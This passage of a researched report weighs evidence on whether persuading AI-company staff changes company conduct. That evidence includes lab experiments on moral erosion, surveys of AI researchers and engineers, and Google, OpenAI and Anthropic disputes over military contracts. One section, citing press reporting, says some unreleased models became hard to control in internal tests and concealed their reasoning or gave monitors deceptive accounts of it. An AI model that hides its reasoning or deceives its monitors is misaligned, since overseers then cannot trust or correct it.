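When she decides alone, *p* is 1 and she refuses if the mice are worth more than €10 to her. If she sees only a one-in-ten chance that her choice will decide the outcome, they have to be worth more than €100. All the mice died in all sixteen groups. Falk and colleagues estimated that participants valued the eight mice at about €71 on average, and that only 8.9 per cent would have killed all eight for €10 if they had decided alone.

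People who thought their own choice was more likely to decide the outcome refused more often (rank correlation 0.54). An estimated 13.6 per cent would have refused regardless of what they expected the rest of the group to do.

The rule that one person's choice was enough to kill the mice did more harm than the greater willingness of people in groups to take the money. If group members had refused as often as people deciding alone, at 54 per cent, the chance of all eight refusing would still have been 0.54⁸, or less than 1 per cent. A campaign that raised the refusal rate to 90 per cent would have saved the mice in only 43 per cent of groups. If the killing had required all eight to agree, at least one person would have refused in almost 99 per cent of groups, even with 58.6 per cent willing to take the money. People might choose differently under another rule, so these figures are only a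 rough guide. But they suggest that a campaigner could gain more by changing whose consent a company needs than by persuading most of its employees.

Falk and colleagues repeated the test with 481 people and a different harm. Participants could keep €10 or give €15 to a charity for children with cancer. In the groups, if even one person kept the money, the charity lost the whole €120 donation. Members of some groups decided simultaneously, while members of others decided in turn and could see earlier choices. Everyone in the groups then played an unexpected second round.

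| Condition | Participants | Took the money, first round | Took the money, second round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mice, deciding alone | 124 | 46.0% | no second round |
| Mice, groups deciding at once | 128 | 58.6% | no second round |
| Charity, deciding alone | 121 | 39.7% | less than one point higher (79 people) |
| Charity, groups deciding at once | 120 | 58.3% | 70.8% |
| Charity, groups deciding in turn | 240 | 72.1% | 86.3% |

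The groups whose members decided one after another most resemble a workplace, where people can see whether a colleague has already agreed to do something. In the first round, about 95 per cent of people took the money if someone before them had already destroyed the donation, compared with about 32 per cent if the donation was still intact. An employee who objects before anyone has begun the work may therefore find more support than one who objects after a colleague has started.

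Setting a good example rarely worked. Seventeen people who went first gave up the money, but the donation survived in only two of their groups (11.8 per cent). People who went first had estimated, on average, a 31.3 per cent chance that their choice would decide the outcome. In the second round, after many had learned how little their restraint had achieved, 76.7 per cent of those who went first took the money, up from 43.3 per cent in the first round.

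These results don't settle the role of repetition. Bartling and colleagues attribute the erosion seen in markets to it, but people who gave to charity alone barely changed when they chose again. One extra round may be too few to weaken people's willingness to give. Repetition may also do the most harm when people learn from it that they are powerless. In that case, a campaign that exaggerates what a single refusal can do may persuade employees to refuse once but not a second time.

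Falk and colleagues found the same reasoning at Enron. Andrew Fastow, the chief financial officer who helped conceal the company's losses before its bankruptcy in 2001, later said that if he had refused, "they would have just found another CFO". He added that this did not excuse him, and compared the argument to defending a murder by saying someone else would have committed it.

An experiment in a dissertation by Holzmann (2026) gives little support to the idea that people who feel replaceable will turn to binding rules instead. Some participants learned that if they gave up a polluting purchase, another consumer could make it. They then voted on whether to put a price on carbon dioxide. Knowing they were replaceable lowered their support by five percentage points when the revenue went to the general state budget, but made no such difference under the other two uses of the money. Total harm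 also rose, which Holzmann attributes to other consumers actually making the purchases rather than to participants expecting them to.

### What a clear norm can do

The excuse that someone else would do it anyway may lose some of its force if everyone around a person agrees that the act is wrong. Bartling and Özdemir (2023), in *The limits to moral erosion in markets*, tested this in a series of experiments where a participant who turned down a profitable but selfish option might see a competitor take it. They compared situations with a clear social norm against the selfish act to situations without one.

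The conclusion became more cautious between the working paper and the journal article. The 2017 working paper, *The Limits to Moral Erosion in Markets*, reported that people did not use the excuse where a norm classified the act as immoral, and were more inclined to act selfishly where no norm existed. In the 2023 journal article, Bartling and Özdemir wrote only that their data were consistent with the possibility that a clear norm "can limit" the excuse.

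Later evidence also counts against the stronger version. In another experimental market, moral restraint broke down completely when competitors could step in, even though participants agreed with a norm that condemned the excuse. People can evidently agree with a norm without giving up money to uphold it, so a norm might need some means of enforcement, such as colleagues who would think less of someone for taking over work that another person had refused.

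This research is the strongest laboratory evidence for trying to persuade employees, because conversations, open letters and professional codes can build norms. It also suggests that campaigners would achieve more by convincing engineers not to replace a colleague who refuses than by persuading one engineer to refuse, since a shared norm weakens everyone's excuse that someone else would do the work anyway. The experiments cannot show how to create such a norm, or whether it would hold if employees were offered large bonuses.

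### Staff who resisted their own company

In *Difficult Decoupling*, the sociologist Turco (2012) used detailed observation to study a company whose employees got in the way of its commercial plan. Motherhood, Inc. offered support and services to new mothers, though many people would prefer to keep that part of life apart from business. The public accepted the idea, but the venture still failed, which Turco attributes to its own staff.

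She explains this by decoupling, meaning that a company that sells care has to keep its commercial practice separate from the caring purpose it presents to customers. The separation reassures customers, who may see only the care, but it can make it harder for the company to win over employees, who can see the commercial practice too. A company that recruits people by talking about its mission may face a similar problem when it asks them to put revenue first.

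The study tests the fourth step, from an employee's act to a result for the company, with money at stake. Turco's evidence shows that resistance from staff can defeat a commercial aim even without public opposition. But it comes from one organisation, so it is little evidence of how often this happens. The result was also a failed project rather than a company that stayed in business and behaved more carefully. If a project failed this way at an AI developer in a race, the work might pass to a rival.

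Newer research has found some of the same tension in technology and media companies. *Organizational Culture as Material for Resistance*, a paper for an August 2026 conference, draws on interviews with employees and labour activists. Many believed strongly in their work and their industry but doubted the ethics of their managers. The culture that made them loyal also gave them arguments for protest, which they could present as part of doing their jobs well. The interviews help explain how employees' beliefs lead them to object, but they don't measure whether managers gave way.

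### Committed managers and outside pressure

Getting a company to adopt a policy is easier than getting it to change its daily practice. Weaver, Treviño and Cochran studied this difference in *Integrated and decoupled corporate social performance* (1999), using survey and archival data on the formal ethics programmes of US corporations. They predicted that outside pressure would produce practices that a company can easily keep separate from its real work, and that commitment from top management would produce both these and practices that affect how the company runs. The data generally supported both predictions.

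Their companion article, *Corporate ethics programs as control systems*, found that factors outside the company had more influence on how much an ethics programme covered, while management's commitment had more influence on how far it relied on policing compliance or on encouraging shared values.

The same researchers surveyed the largest US industrial and service companies, and 254 responded. Most of those with formal ethics programmes were only "going through the motions", according to Newswise's *How serious is big business about ethics*. Companies proud of their programmes are probably more willing to answer such a survey, so the problem may have been more common than the survey found.

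These findings concern the fifth step, in which a decision has to become lasting practice. They support persuading the few people at the top, because a leader who wants a safeguard to work can give it staff, time and authority. But commitment at the top was associated with superficial practices as well as serious ones, so a chief executive's sincerity does not guarantee a serious programme. Running a serious programme may also make managers more committed, so the direction of cause is uncertain. The research treats "external pressure" as a broad category, and its results may not apply to a regulator that can inspect a company's conduct.

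### Training managers or giving someone the job

Research on workplace diversity compares changing minds with changing structures more directly. In *Best Practices or Best Guesses?* (2006), Alexandra Kalev, Frank Dobbin and Erin Kelly combined federal workforce records for 708 private US workplaces from 1971 to 2002 with a survey of when each had adopted various diversity measures. They examined how the shares of white women, Black women and Black men in management changed after a workplace adopted a measure.

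Some employers tried to reduce bias in individual managers through training and performance evaluations, which did the least to raise the share of managers from groups facing that bias. Others set up mentoring and networking programmes for people who might otherwise be isolated, and these had modest effects. A third group made somebody responsible for results, through an affirmative action plan, a committee or a dedicated member of staff, and this led to the broadest gains.

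Training also worked better in workplaces that had made someone responsible for following up. This is probably because managers return from training to the same deadlines, even if they mean well, and someone whose job is to follow up will still be asking them about the figures months later. Persuasion may therefore be more useful when a company has a structure for acting on it than as a substitute for that structure.

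This evidence covers every step from belief to lasting conduct, over three decades and in hundreds of real organisations. But employers chose which measures to adopt, and those that appointed a responsible person may have been more serious from the start. Employer-arranged training also differs from persuasion by a trusted colleague. The closest parallel in AI would be a comparison between a company that gives its engineers a course on catastrophic risk and one that names a person who must account for every release.

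### How far this carries over to AI companies

The students in the mouse experiment had €10 at stake, far less than Anthropic's employees hold in equity. But the harm that worried employees fear is also far greater than the death of eight mice, and the decision to object depends on both the money and the harm. Suppose that objecting would cost an engineer $5 million and had one chance in a thousand of stopping a release. She would object only if stopping it were worth more than $5 billion to her. Nobody values mice that highly, but an engineer who believed that the release could kill millions of people might well object. A small chance of success should therefore discourage her less than it discouraged the students, provided she thinks the danger comes from this particular model.

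The experiments also made participants fully replaceable, since anyone in the group could instantly destroy the mice or the donation. A frontier AI developer cannot replace a leading researcher so easily, so the laboratory results probably overstate how much people with rare skills can rely on the excuse that someone else would do it. But even an engineer who is hard to replace can tell herself that a competitor would release a similar model.

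Who does the work can also change how much harm results. Falk and colleagues mention a British case that is closer to the AI argument than their experiments are. In 2016 Boris Johnson, then foreign secretary, opposed suspending arms sales to Saudi Arabia, arguing that less scrupulous suppliers would fill the gap. Many employees defend working at a careful AI company similarly. Falk and colleagues suspect that such arguments are often just excuses, but their experiments cannot test that suspicion, because no participant who took money for a mouse's death could cause less harm than another.

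The moral choice in the laboratory was clear, since few people would call it admirable to take €10 from children with cancer. AI researchers, however, disagree about whether a release is dangerous and whether staying or leaving is the responsible course. The protection that Bartling and Özdemir found depends on a clear norm, and if most people at a company believe that the world is safer with their employer in the lead, the norm there may favour carrying on. It would also be a mistake to assume that 13.6 per cent of a company's engineers would refuse on principle, because people with the firmest objections to building frontier models are the least likely to have applied.

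Unlike the students, who decided privately and could not make agreements, employees can talk, promise to act together and find out who would keep the promise. This is a large advantage, because eight people who each think themselves powerless may be decisive as a group. These experiments are therefore a poor guide to organised action.

The workplace studies involved real employers and real money, but none followed a company whose ordinary employees stood to make fortunes from a launch. Kalev and colleagues could count their outcome the same way every year. AI companies have no agreed measure of whether a release decision was careful, so a person made responsible for safety could keep excellent records while release decisions became less careful.

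The finding most likely to hold despite these differences is that the result depends on whose agreement is necessary, because this follows from how a decision is made rather than from the size of the reward. If any one of several teams can finish a model, one team's refusal achieves little. Persuading a particular safety team could stop a release that needs its signature, but the company's leaders would then have a strong reason to change the team or remove the requirement, especially when the delay is expensive.

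## Surveys and interviews with people who build AI

An AI researcher may come to believe that a model is dangerous but do nothing about it at work, or may try to act and find that she has no power over the decision. Surveys and interviews can distinguish these cases because AI staff can report whether an argument changed their minds, what they did afterwards, and whether they felt able to change anything. An hour's conversation can change what researchers believe, but far fewer act on their new beliefs, and those who do often find that someone else makes the decision.

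### Changing researchers' minds

In February and March 2022, before the release of ChatGPT, Vael Gates interviewed 97 AI researchers for 40 to 60 minutes each. Most had submitted papers to leading machine-learning conferences. Gates asked them whether they found two arguments valid. The first was that highly intelligent systems will fail to do exactly what their designers intend, and that this is dangerous. The second was that such systems will have an incentive to stop people from shutting them down or limiting them.

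Five or six months after the interviews, Gates emailed 86 of the interviewees two yes-or-no questions, and 82 replied. *Predicting researcher interest in AI alignment* reports that 51 per cent said the interview had a lasting effect on their beliefs, and 15 per cent said it had led them to take new actions at work. If all 82 answered both questions, those percentages represent about 42 and 12 people.

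These are large effects for a single conversation. The interviews took about 80 hours in total, or nearly seven hours for each person who reported a new action. But a lasting effect could include greater confidence that the danger is exaggerated, and a new action could be as small as reading a paper. Some people may have said yes out of politeness, since their interviewer was the one asking. The study also had no comparison group, so nobody knows how many would have changed their minds anyway.

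Gates found that researchers who said during the interview that they had changed their minds were more likely to report a lasting effect months later (rank correlation 0.49, among 50 people). Agreeing with the two arguments predicted neither lasting beliefs nor new actions. None of those who took new actions had said they would be interested in working on alignment, the effort to make AI systems do what their designers intend. This may be chance, because only 13 researchers had expressed such an interest. If each had the same 15 per cent chance of acting as everyone else, there was about a one-in-eight chance that none of them would (0.85¹³ ≈ 0.12). Even so, a campaigner who follows up only with people who express interest could miss some who would act.

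Researchers who accepted both arguments tended to work at higher-ranked universities. If the same pattern holds inside companies, the employees a company most needs to keep may be no harder to persuade than the rest. But Gates compared dozens of variables without correcting for multiple comparisons, so some of the correlations are probably due to chance.

In the interviews, researchers considering alignment work wanted to hear about specific problems close to their existing skills. They preferred technical material by other machine-learning researchers to philosophical material, according to *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), which summarises Gates's findings. A colleague with a concrete technical worry may therefore persuade them more easily than an outside campaigner.

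*Why do Experts Disagree* also warns that survey results from only a few years ago may no longer hold, because ChatGPT changed how people saw progress towards human-level AI. Some staff at Anthropic are now convinced that AI is dangerous, and for them the open question is what the company should do about it. Evan Hubinger, a safety lead there, wrote in September 2026, "We really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans!" (quoted in The Straits Times, *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI*).

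Newer research on how to influence AI staff has produced proposals but little testing. *AI Workers, Geopolitics, and Algorithmic Collective Action* argues that governments gain power from large AI companies and so hesitate to constrain them, which makes it more important to reach the workers directly. Its author, Sydney Reis of the University of Oxford, has since sketched a tool for doing so (*Design Concept*, 2026). An AI system would lead a tech worker through a story about technology and power that mentions no real countries. The worker's choices would shape the story and determine which of about ten "archetypes", modelled on historical technologists and leaders, they receive. Colleagues would then discuss their results in a workshop of up to an hour.

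Reis has not yet built the tool or tried it on anyone. Reis assumes that reflection will lead to more responsible technology, but campaigners need to know whether it does. Reis also does not settle how researchers could tell whether meaningful reflection had happened. Workers would ideally use the tool at work, so their employer would have to allow it. A company racing to release a model has little reason to host a workshop that might lead its engineers to refuse work.

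### Acting on a belief

By Gates's own figures, fewer than a third of the people whose beliefs changed did anything new at work, even assuming that everyone who took a new action had also changed their beliefs.

A later survey, of 421 software developers in 2024, found a similar gap. IT Brew's *What to do when faced with a moral dilemma as a developer* (2026) describes the research, which came from the University of Oslo and the Peace Research Institute Oslo. More than half of the developers had felt regret about the social impact of a project at their current company, but most admitted they would ignore the problem if their work put them in a compromising position. The true share may be higher, because people rarely overstate their unwillingness to act. Leaving seems to be less common than regret, since 16 per cent had left in the British survey that Belfield cites.

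People are more likely to act when acting is easy. In *Guardrails versus Gatekeepers*, Smith, Luka and colleagues (2026) studied product managers, who decide what a team works on and get its products ready for customers. They interviewed 25 product managers in the United States and surveyed 303 people in product-management jobs, mostly in the US, Britain and Canada, about their use of generative AI. About 80 per cent of the survey respondents had taken at least one step to use the technology responsibly. Steps that needed little time and no permission were generally more common than those that needed a specialist team.

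| Practice | Share who had done it | More common where the company offered clear incentives? |
|---|---|---|
| Protecting data privacy | 46.9% | No clear link |
| Taking training in responsible AI | 42.6% | Yes |
| Asking about a model's data or limitations | 38.3% | Yes |
| Documenting data and models, or similar openness | 30.7% | No clear link |
| Using methods that explain a model's output | 30.4% | Yes |
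| Testing for bias | 30.0% | Yes |
| Auditing AI tools | 25.4% | Yes |
| Attacking a model to find its weaknesses | 14.2% | Yes |

All eight practices were more common where leaders were committed to responsible AI or the company had principles or a policy on it. The largest difference was in adversarial testing, in which people attack a model to find its weaknesses. The odds that a respondent had done it were 14.4 times as high where the company had a policy on generative AI. Smith and colleagues describe this as "up to fourteen times more likely", but odds ratios overstate how much more likely something is. For example, if 5 per cent of people at companies without a policy did such testing, odds 14.4 times as high would mean that about 43 per cent did at companies with one, which is between eight and nine times the share.

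This does not prove that a policy causes more testing. A company that already cared about safety might adopt both, and the same person reported the company's policies and their own conduct, so a generally positive view of an employer could inflate both answers. The eight practices that Smith and colleagues measured also leave out the most relevant action, delaying a product, which they class among the steps that need the organisation's backing. Protecting customers' data rarely makes a company miss a launch date, so we can infer little from the 80 per cent who did something about how many would try to block or delay a release.

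### Waiting for someone higher up

In *It's about power*, Widder, Zhen and colleagues (2023) asked software engineers what ethical concerns they had and what they felt able to do about them. The engineers named their own concerns, including military uses and privacy, whereas earlier research had often asked about a principle chosen in advance, such as fairness. The study draws on 115 survey responses and 21 interviews across five continents, and includes people at non-profits, contractors and firms outside the technology industry.

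The engineers could identify problems but often couldn't resolve them because of insecure personal circumstances and their employers' incentives. Even relatively powerful engineers often lacked the power to settle a concern. Widder and colleagues concluded that people need help building collective power as well as recognising ethical issues. This is direct evidence against campaigns that only raise awareness.

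Ethics specialists, whose job was to raise such concerns, described much the same experience. *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (Ali, Christin and colleagues, 2023) draws on 25 interviews, mostly with current or former responsible AI staff at technology companies, and about 40 hours of observation at talks and industry events. The specialists' colleagues were friendly, and one interviewee recalled the typical reaction as "I'm happy to help you." The specialists had largely persuaded these colleagues, but they lacked the authority and resources to get their recommendations carried out.

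Ali and colleagues trace this to how the companies worked. Companies put product launches first, so recommendations that might delay one were likely to go unaddressed. They rewarded staff for measurable results, and prevented harms are hard to measure. Frequent reorganisations also broke up the relationships the specialists relied on, so someone who had spent months winning over a product team might have to start again with a new one. Because companies gave them so little support, people who raised concerns bore the risk themselves, and those from marginalised backgrounds suffered most from it.

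Many engineers and ethics specialists saw the product manager as the person they had to convince. When Smith and colleagues asked product managers, they mostly disagreed. They described themselves as "guardrails" who uphold standards set by senior management, and thought the real decisions were made higher up. Some, usually at larger companies, assumed that another team was already dealing with responsibility. One, called Jae in the study, said that "promotions and rewards are very tied to shipping stuff", which gives managers a strong reason not to look closely for problems.

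If engineers wait for product managers and product managers wait for executives, a campaigner can persuade people at every level without finding anyone who feels entitled to stop a launch. This only partly supports the sceptics' claim that a few leaders decide, because the interviews record how much power people think they have. A product manager may lack the authority to delay a release, or she may find it convenient to believe so because it spares her a difficult argument. Smith and colleagues recognise this second possibility and call it a moral hazard. Only a case in which product managers tried to stop a launch could show which explanation is right.

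Strong leaders can make it easier for employees to object. Another product manager, Arjun, said that when leaders show they take responsibility seriously, everyone else feels free to voice their worries. Smith and colleagues also mention research on German start-ups where ethical practices took hold because the companies already made decisions in groups. Both examples suggest that a campaigner could try to change who takes part in a decision, as well as what each person believes.

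### Who agrees to talk

These studies leave out most of the people approached and probably nearly everyone at frontier AI developers. Ali and colleagues contacted more than 150 people to obtain 25 interviews. Many declined because of non-disclosure agreements or advice from company lawyers, and four of the 25 interviewees refused to be recorded.

Self-selection can considerably skew interview results. Suppose that half of all ethics specialists feel powerless, and that those who do are three times as likely to accept an interview. Three-quarters of the interviewees would then report feeling powerless. Interviews could also understate the problem, since the people with the most serious stories may have signed the strictest agreements. The interviews are good evidence of how companies block objections, but with so many refusals they are poor evidence of how often this happens.

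A large Californian technology company circulated the call for interviews with product managers among its employees and partners, and promised not to see their answers. Google funded the research. The survey respondents came through an online platform that paid them $4 each, and only about a fifth of them worked in IT. They could qualify by using a chatbot at work, even if they hadn't helped to build one.

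The companies in Ali and colleagues' study had at least about 6,000 employees, more than Anthropic has now. None of these studies looked separately at people with tens of millions of dollars in unvested equity, or at staff with access to a model more capable than anything their company had released. Someone in that position may feel more powerful than an ethics specialist did in 2022 because she is harder to replace, but she also has far more to lose.

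### Divisions at Anthropic and OpenAI

The closest thing to a survey of staff at frontier AI companies is a news article, *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026), which Axios published on 24 November. It cited more than two dozen sources familiar with debates inside the two companies. They said that many employees no longer believed the most advanced internal models could be released safely. They also said that the models had become difficult or impossible to control in internal tests, and that some concealed their reasoning or gave monitors a deceptive account of it.

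Some sources thought that researchers could fix the problem, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models. There was also debate about keeping frontier models for internal use. An engineer who thinks a model is too dangerous to release may therefore be content for her company to keep using it, even to help build the next one. An Anthropic spokesperson told Mills that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe", so the company's official position on this was stricter than that of some people worried about release.

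Employees with direct knowledge of the models also feared that executives would choose profits over safety, and several thought executives had lost touch with how severe the risks were. These employees already believed the risks were serious, so there was little need to persuade them of that, but they lacked confidence that their employer would act on those risks.

Later coverage that repeats Mills's original report adds no independent confirmation. Her sources are not a representative sample of the staff. Some may not work at either company, and even two dozen Anthropic employees would be only about 0.5% of its workforce. The phrase "many employees" could mean fifty people or two thousand, whereas outsiders can count the 1,171 signatures on *Pacing the Frontier*. Anonymity probably made the sources more candid, especially after OpenAI had fired three researchers over sensitive information.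 But it also prevents readers from knowing how senior the sources are and what they stand to gain or lose.

A dispute the next day showed how hard such claims are to check. Mills (2026), in *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, described a debate over whether people should willingly step aside for AI. According to Lotz's summary of the reporting in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (2026), some Anthropic employees had come to agree that humanity would safely hand over authority to superintelligent systems. The Straits Times reported that Amodei called it "absurd" to suggest he wanted people to surrender their free will. He was answering for himself, so his denial doesn't establish what his employees think. If Mills is right about them, some of the staff whom campaigners hope to recruit want nearly the opposite of what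 the campaigners want.

On 30 November, six days after the first article, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pre-training its next system until at least January. Pre-training is the first stage of building a model. According to Lotz, the company would also try waiting 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it for research to improve later ones. The employees' comments to Axios may not have caused the delay, because Anthropic's spokesperson had already told Mills that the company had delayed pre-training for a recent model to allow for more security. If that was the same model, the decision came before the article. Employees may still have pressed for the delay in private, since their worries must have existed before Mills reported them. However, Amodei called the decision proactive and said that no security incident had prompted it, and neither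 article describes an objection from staff that led to it.

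## Employee campaigns against military contracts, 2018 to 2026

Google's employees have campaigned against the company's military work since 2018, which comes close to a repeated test of whether staff pressure can outweigh money. The employer and the issue stayed the same while the labour market, the competition and the politics changed. Refusing a military customer differs from delaying an unsafe model, but both require a company to give up revenue because its staff object. Military work and model safety also overlapped in 2026, when Google agreed to adjust its models' safety filters at the US government's request.

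### Project Maven

Project Maven was a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone footage, partly to help select targets. The press reported Google's role in March 2018, after employees had discussed it on an internal mailing list. Thousands of employees signed a petition against it, and several resigned. Nolan (2026) recounts in *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts* that managers resisted at first and then decided not to renew the contract. Google also published AI principles that June, pledging not to develop AI for weapons or for surveillance that violates internationally accepted norms.

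Maven meets most of the tests for crediting a company's decision to its staff. Employees objected first, managers resisted and then gave way, and no accident or new law explains the decision instead. Google also gave up business, though little for a company its size. Press reports at the time put the first contract at about $9 million, and leaked emails suggested that executives hoped for as much as $250 million a year. Even that was less than a quarter of one per cent of Google's annual revenue, which already exceeded $100 billion. On the illustrative figures used earlier for the cost of losing researchers, 25 credible threats to leave would have matched $250 million, even if all of it had been profit.

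The employees changed what Google did but did not stop the work they objected to. The Pentagon continued Maven without Google. According to Computer Weekly's *Google AI workers vote to unionise over IDF and US military tech*, the US military has reportedly used Maven for targeting in the Iran war.

### Dismissals over Nimbus and the end of the pledge

Nolan reports that Google was wary of American defence projects after Maven. But in 2021 it joined Amazon in Project Nimbus, a $1.2 billion contract to provide cloud computing and AI to Israel's government and military. The pledge didn't clearly rule this out, because a general cloud service is not a weapon, whatever a customer later does with it.

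Employees held sit-ins at Google's offices in 2024 to protest against the Nimbus contract. Google fired 28 of those involved, according to The National's *Google workers demand union recognition over AI for Israeli military* (2026), and kept the contract. In 2018, by contrast, Google had changed course under pressure from its staff.

The dismissals also brought the campaign to new people. Sofia Liguori, who worked on power flow in electricity grids at Google DeepMind in London, said she learned of Nimbus only because Google had fired people in the United States for protesting against it. A colleague who was leaving for ethical reasons later introduced her to union organisers, and in February 2026 she helped organise a demonstration outside the London office, according to HR NEWS's *The DeepMind Engineer Who Quit Over Gaza*. One case is not enough to establish how often this happens, but a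 company that fires people to end a protest risks publicising it.

In February 2025 Google removed the weapons pledge from its website. The pledge had lasted more than six and a half years, far longer than Anthropic's commitment to pause, so the Maven campaign did achieve some lasting change, though perhaps less than its organisers believed. Google kept the pledge after the news coverage ended but dropped it once there was again a strong commercial and political reason to do so, and nobody outside the company could enforce it.

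### The classified Pentagon deal

In the spring of 2026, Google agreed to let the US military use its Gemini models on classified networks for "any lawful purpose". Close to 600 employees signed an open letter when news of the likely deal leaked, and a DeepMind researcher told Nolan that the number later reached about a thousand. Google signed the deal anyway and told staff in a memo that it "proudly" works with the military and would continue to do so.

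The contract states that Google's AI "should not be used for" domestic mass surveillance or autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight. Experts told Nolan that this wording places no enforceable duty on the Pentagon. Engadget's *Google’s Pentagon AI deal reportedly drove the DeepMind team to unionize* relays a report that Google has no right to control or veto how the government uses its technology. Charlie Bullock, a researcher at the think tank LawAI, reads the terms as requiring Google to remove technical safeguards that block lawful government use. Alex Turner, a DeepMind research scientist who says he spent two months trying to prevent the deal, wrote that Google had committed to modify its safety filters on request. The employees therefore lost on safety as well as on the choice of customer.

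Part of their difficulty was reaching one another. According to the DeepMind researcher, Google never clearly told its staff that it was negotiating the contract or had signed it, and some colleagues had not heard of the letter. Laura Nolan, who resigned from Google over Maven, says the company learned from that dispute to crack down on internal communication. It closed many of its mailing lists and its internal social network. Such measures stop a campaign before anyone can be persuaded.

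OpenAI faced more resistance over a similar agreement and conceded more. Employees objected, customers boycotted ChatGPT, and at least one senior employee resigned. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, apologised for a deal he called "sloppy and opportunistic", and said the company would renegotiate parts of it. Bullock thought OpenAI's contract seemed to guarantee that the government would not use its models for certain kinds of domestic surveillance, a guarantee missing from Google's. But OpenAI has published less of its contract than Google has, and other clauses may undermine the guarantee. If the pressure worked, it changed the terms of the deal but did not stop it. Since staff and customers protested at the same time, nobody can say how much each contributed.

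### Anthropic's refusal

Anthropic rejected the "all lawful purposes" wording because of the same two uses, mass surveillance and autonomous weapons. In response, the Pentagon ordered the military and all defence contractors to stop using Anthropic's products within six months and labelled the company a "supply chain risk". Anthropic was still challenging that label in court in May 2026.

In July 2025 the Pentagon had awarded Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each, so Anthropic's direct loss was modest, at most just over 1 per cent of its revenue in the first half of 2026. The label put far more revenue at risk, because it pressured every company that sells to the Pentagon to stop using Claude. Anthropic's sales kept growing very fast, but outsiders can't tell how much faster they would have grown without the dispute.

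Anthropic's leaders accepted a commercial cost rather than waiting for their staff to impose one. This counts against the claim that only companies that maximise profit can stay at the frontier, since Anthropic defied a powerful customer and later raised tens of billions of dollars from investors. It is much weaker evidence that persuading employees works, because Nolan describes no staff campaign that led to the refusal. Anthropic's leaders may have expected resignations if they gave in, but they may equally have held these views from the start. Refusing could also have brought some commercial benefit, since customers were boycotting a competitor for doing the opposite.

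Employees of Google and OpenAI signed a letter supporting Anthropic's position, which was unusual because their employers stood to gain from Anthropic's exclusion. Both companies nevertheless agreed to the wording Anthropic had rejected, even though OpenAI had publicly supported Anthropic's limits. The letter targeted a real weakness in the Pentagon's position, because the government could punish one company for refusing only as long as others were willing to supply it. If Google and OpenAI had also refused, each would have faced less risk than Anthropic did alone. Their employees could ask for a joint refusal but had no way to commit the companies to one.

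### Why 2018 and 2026 ended differently

Money doesn't explain the change well. A contract worth up to $200 million would matter even less to Google in 2026 than $250 million a year would have in 2018. But refusing had become riskier. In 2018 Google could turn down one project and keep its other government customers. After the Pentagon's treatment of Anthropic, Google could argue that refusing would expose it to serious legal and business risks.

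Google could also point to its rivals, since OpenAI, xAI, Nvidia, Microsoft and Amazon had all agreed to comparable terms. A Google executive who shared the employees' worries could therefore conclude that refusing would hurt the company without keeping AI off classified networks. Executives could have used the same excuse in 2018, and it would have been accurate, since Maven continued. But in 2026 the substitutes were well known and already under contract.

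The political climate had changed before these events. Google dropped its pledge against weapons work more than a year before it signed the classified deal, and before Anthropic's negotiations with the Pentagon collapsed. Fear of being punished as Anthropic was may explain why Google did not back down in April 2026, but not why it had already dropped the pledge.

Current and former employees also told Nolan that workers had lost leverage because of layoffs, cost-cutting and the prospect that AI would replace engineers. This is plausible for Google as a whole, but less so for the people who build Gemini. *DeepMind Employees Have Leverage* (Steinhorn, 2026) reports that DeepMind hasn't had layoffs in years and that its human resources team worries a great deal about losing people. Steinhorn's sources support the union and have an interest in sounding strong, while some of Nolan's were explaining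 a defeat. Both accounts could be accurate if leverage has become concentrated in a few teams.

Employees also did less in 2026. About a thousand signed the petition, compared with thousands in 2018, when several people also resigned over Maven and engineers could easily find other work. Because so many conditions changed together, two cases can't establish which mattered most. Google may have become harder to influence, or employees may have put less pressure on it. Nobody has yet tested how it would respond if the Gemini team stopped work, which would hurt the company much more than a letter does.

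### What the larger counts leave out

*$100,000 or the Robot Gets it! Tech Workers' Resistance Guide* (Abdalla, 2025) identified 153 separate political actions by Google and Microsoft employees up to March 2025, using a search of US newspapers that returned 11,859 articles. Anonymous leaks to the press accounted for 33 of the actions, petitions and other quiet internal protests for another 33, and lawsuits for 25. Only 22 concerned Palestine or war, about half as many as concerned pay, benefits and employment status. Reported actions peaked in the late 2010s.

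Abdalla argues that campaigns have succeeded less often since then, partly because companies now retaliate more against activists and sign contracts with clauses that prevent them from cancelling under pressure from their workers. Even if a campaign persuades the chief executive, the company may be unable to cancel without breaking such a contract. This makes it more important for employees to object before the company signs.

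The claim that employee campaigns have become less successful rests on well-known examples rather than a measured success rate. Google's early reversals include Maven and Project Dragonfly, a plan for a censored search engine in China. The more recent examples are mostly defeats. Google's record on military work fits this pattern, but it is hardly independent evidence because it includes many of the same cases.

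An earlier analysis has a similar limit. *Tech Worker Organizing for Power and Accountability*, which Boag and colleagues presented at FAccT 2022, a conference on fairness and accountability in computing, described about 150 documented collective actions and examined several successful campaigns closely. Studying successes can show how employees won, but not how many others tried the same thing and lost.

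Unreported failures could greatly distort the apparent success rate. Suppose that employees run 100 campaigns and win 10. If newspapers report eight of the wins but only 18 of the 90 defeats, readers see 26 campaigns with a success rate of 31 per cent, three times the true figure. Now suppose that reporters become more interested in conflict at technology companies and cover 36 of the defeats, but still only eight wins. The apparent success rate drops to 18 per cent, although employees win as often as before. Such a change could explain part of the decline that Abdalla describes. Abdalla acknowledges that editors' choices affect the data and that the study could not correct for them.

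Some successes also go unreported. If managers decline to bid for a contract because they remember Maven, there is no protest for newspapers to cover. Google's years of caution about American defence work may include several such decisions.

Abdalla asked current and recent staff of the two companies who had taken part in such actions to rank 37 tactics by risk and impact. Five people completed a full set of comparisons. Among forms of protest, they rated strikes and disruption at work as having the most impact and the most risk. They thought that resigning publicly achieved much more than resigning quietly, at only slightly greater risk. These rankings reflect the impressions of a few committed activists and don't measure what companies did. Still, they suggest that people with experience expect little from the low-risk tactics that newspapers report most often.

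Abdalla concludes that the movement needs a more radical wing, which could make moderate demands look reasonable to managers. The research cited for this is mixed, and one study found that violent radical groups brought more repression. Staff at DeepMind have chosen a more conventional way to make themselves harder to ignore.

### The union drive at Google DeepMind

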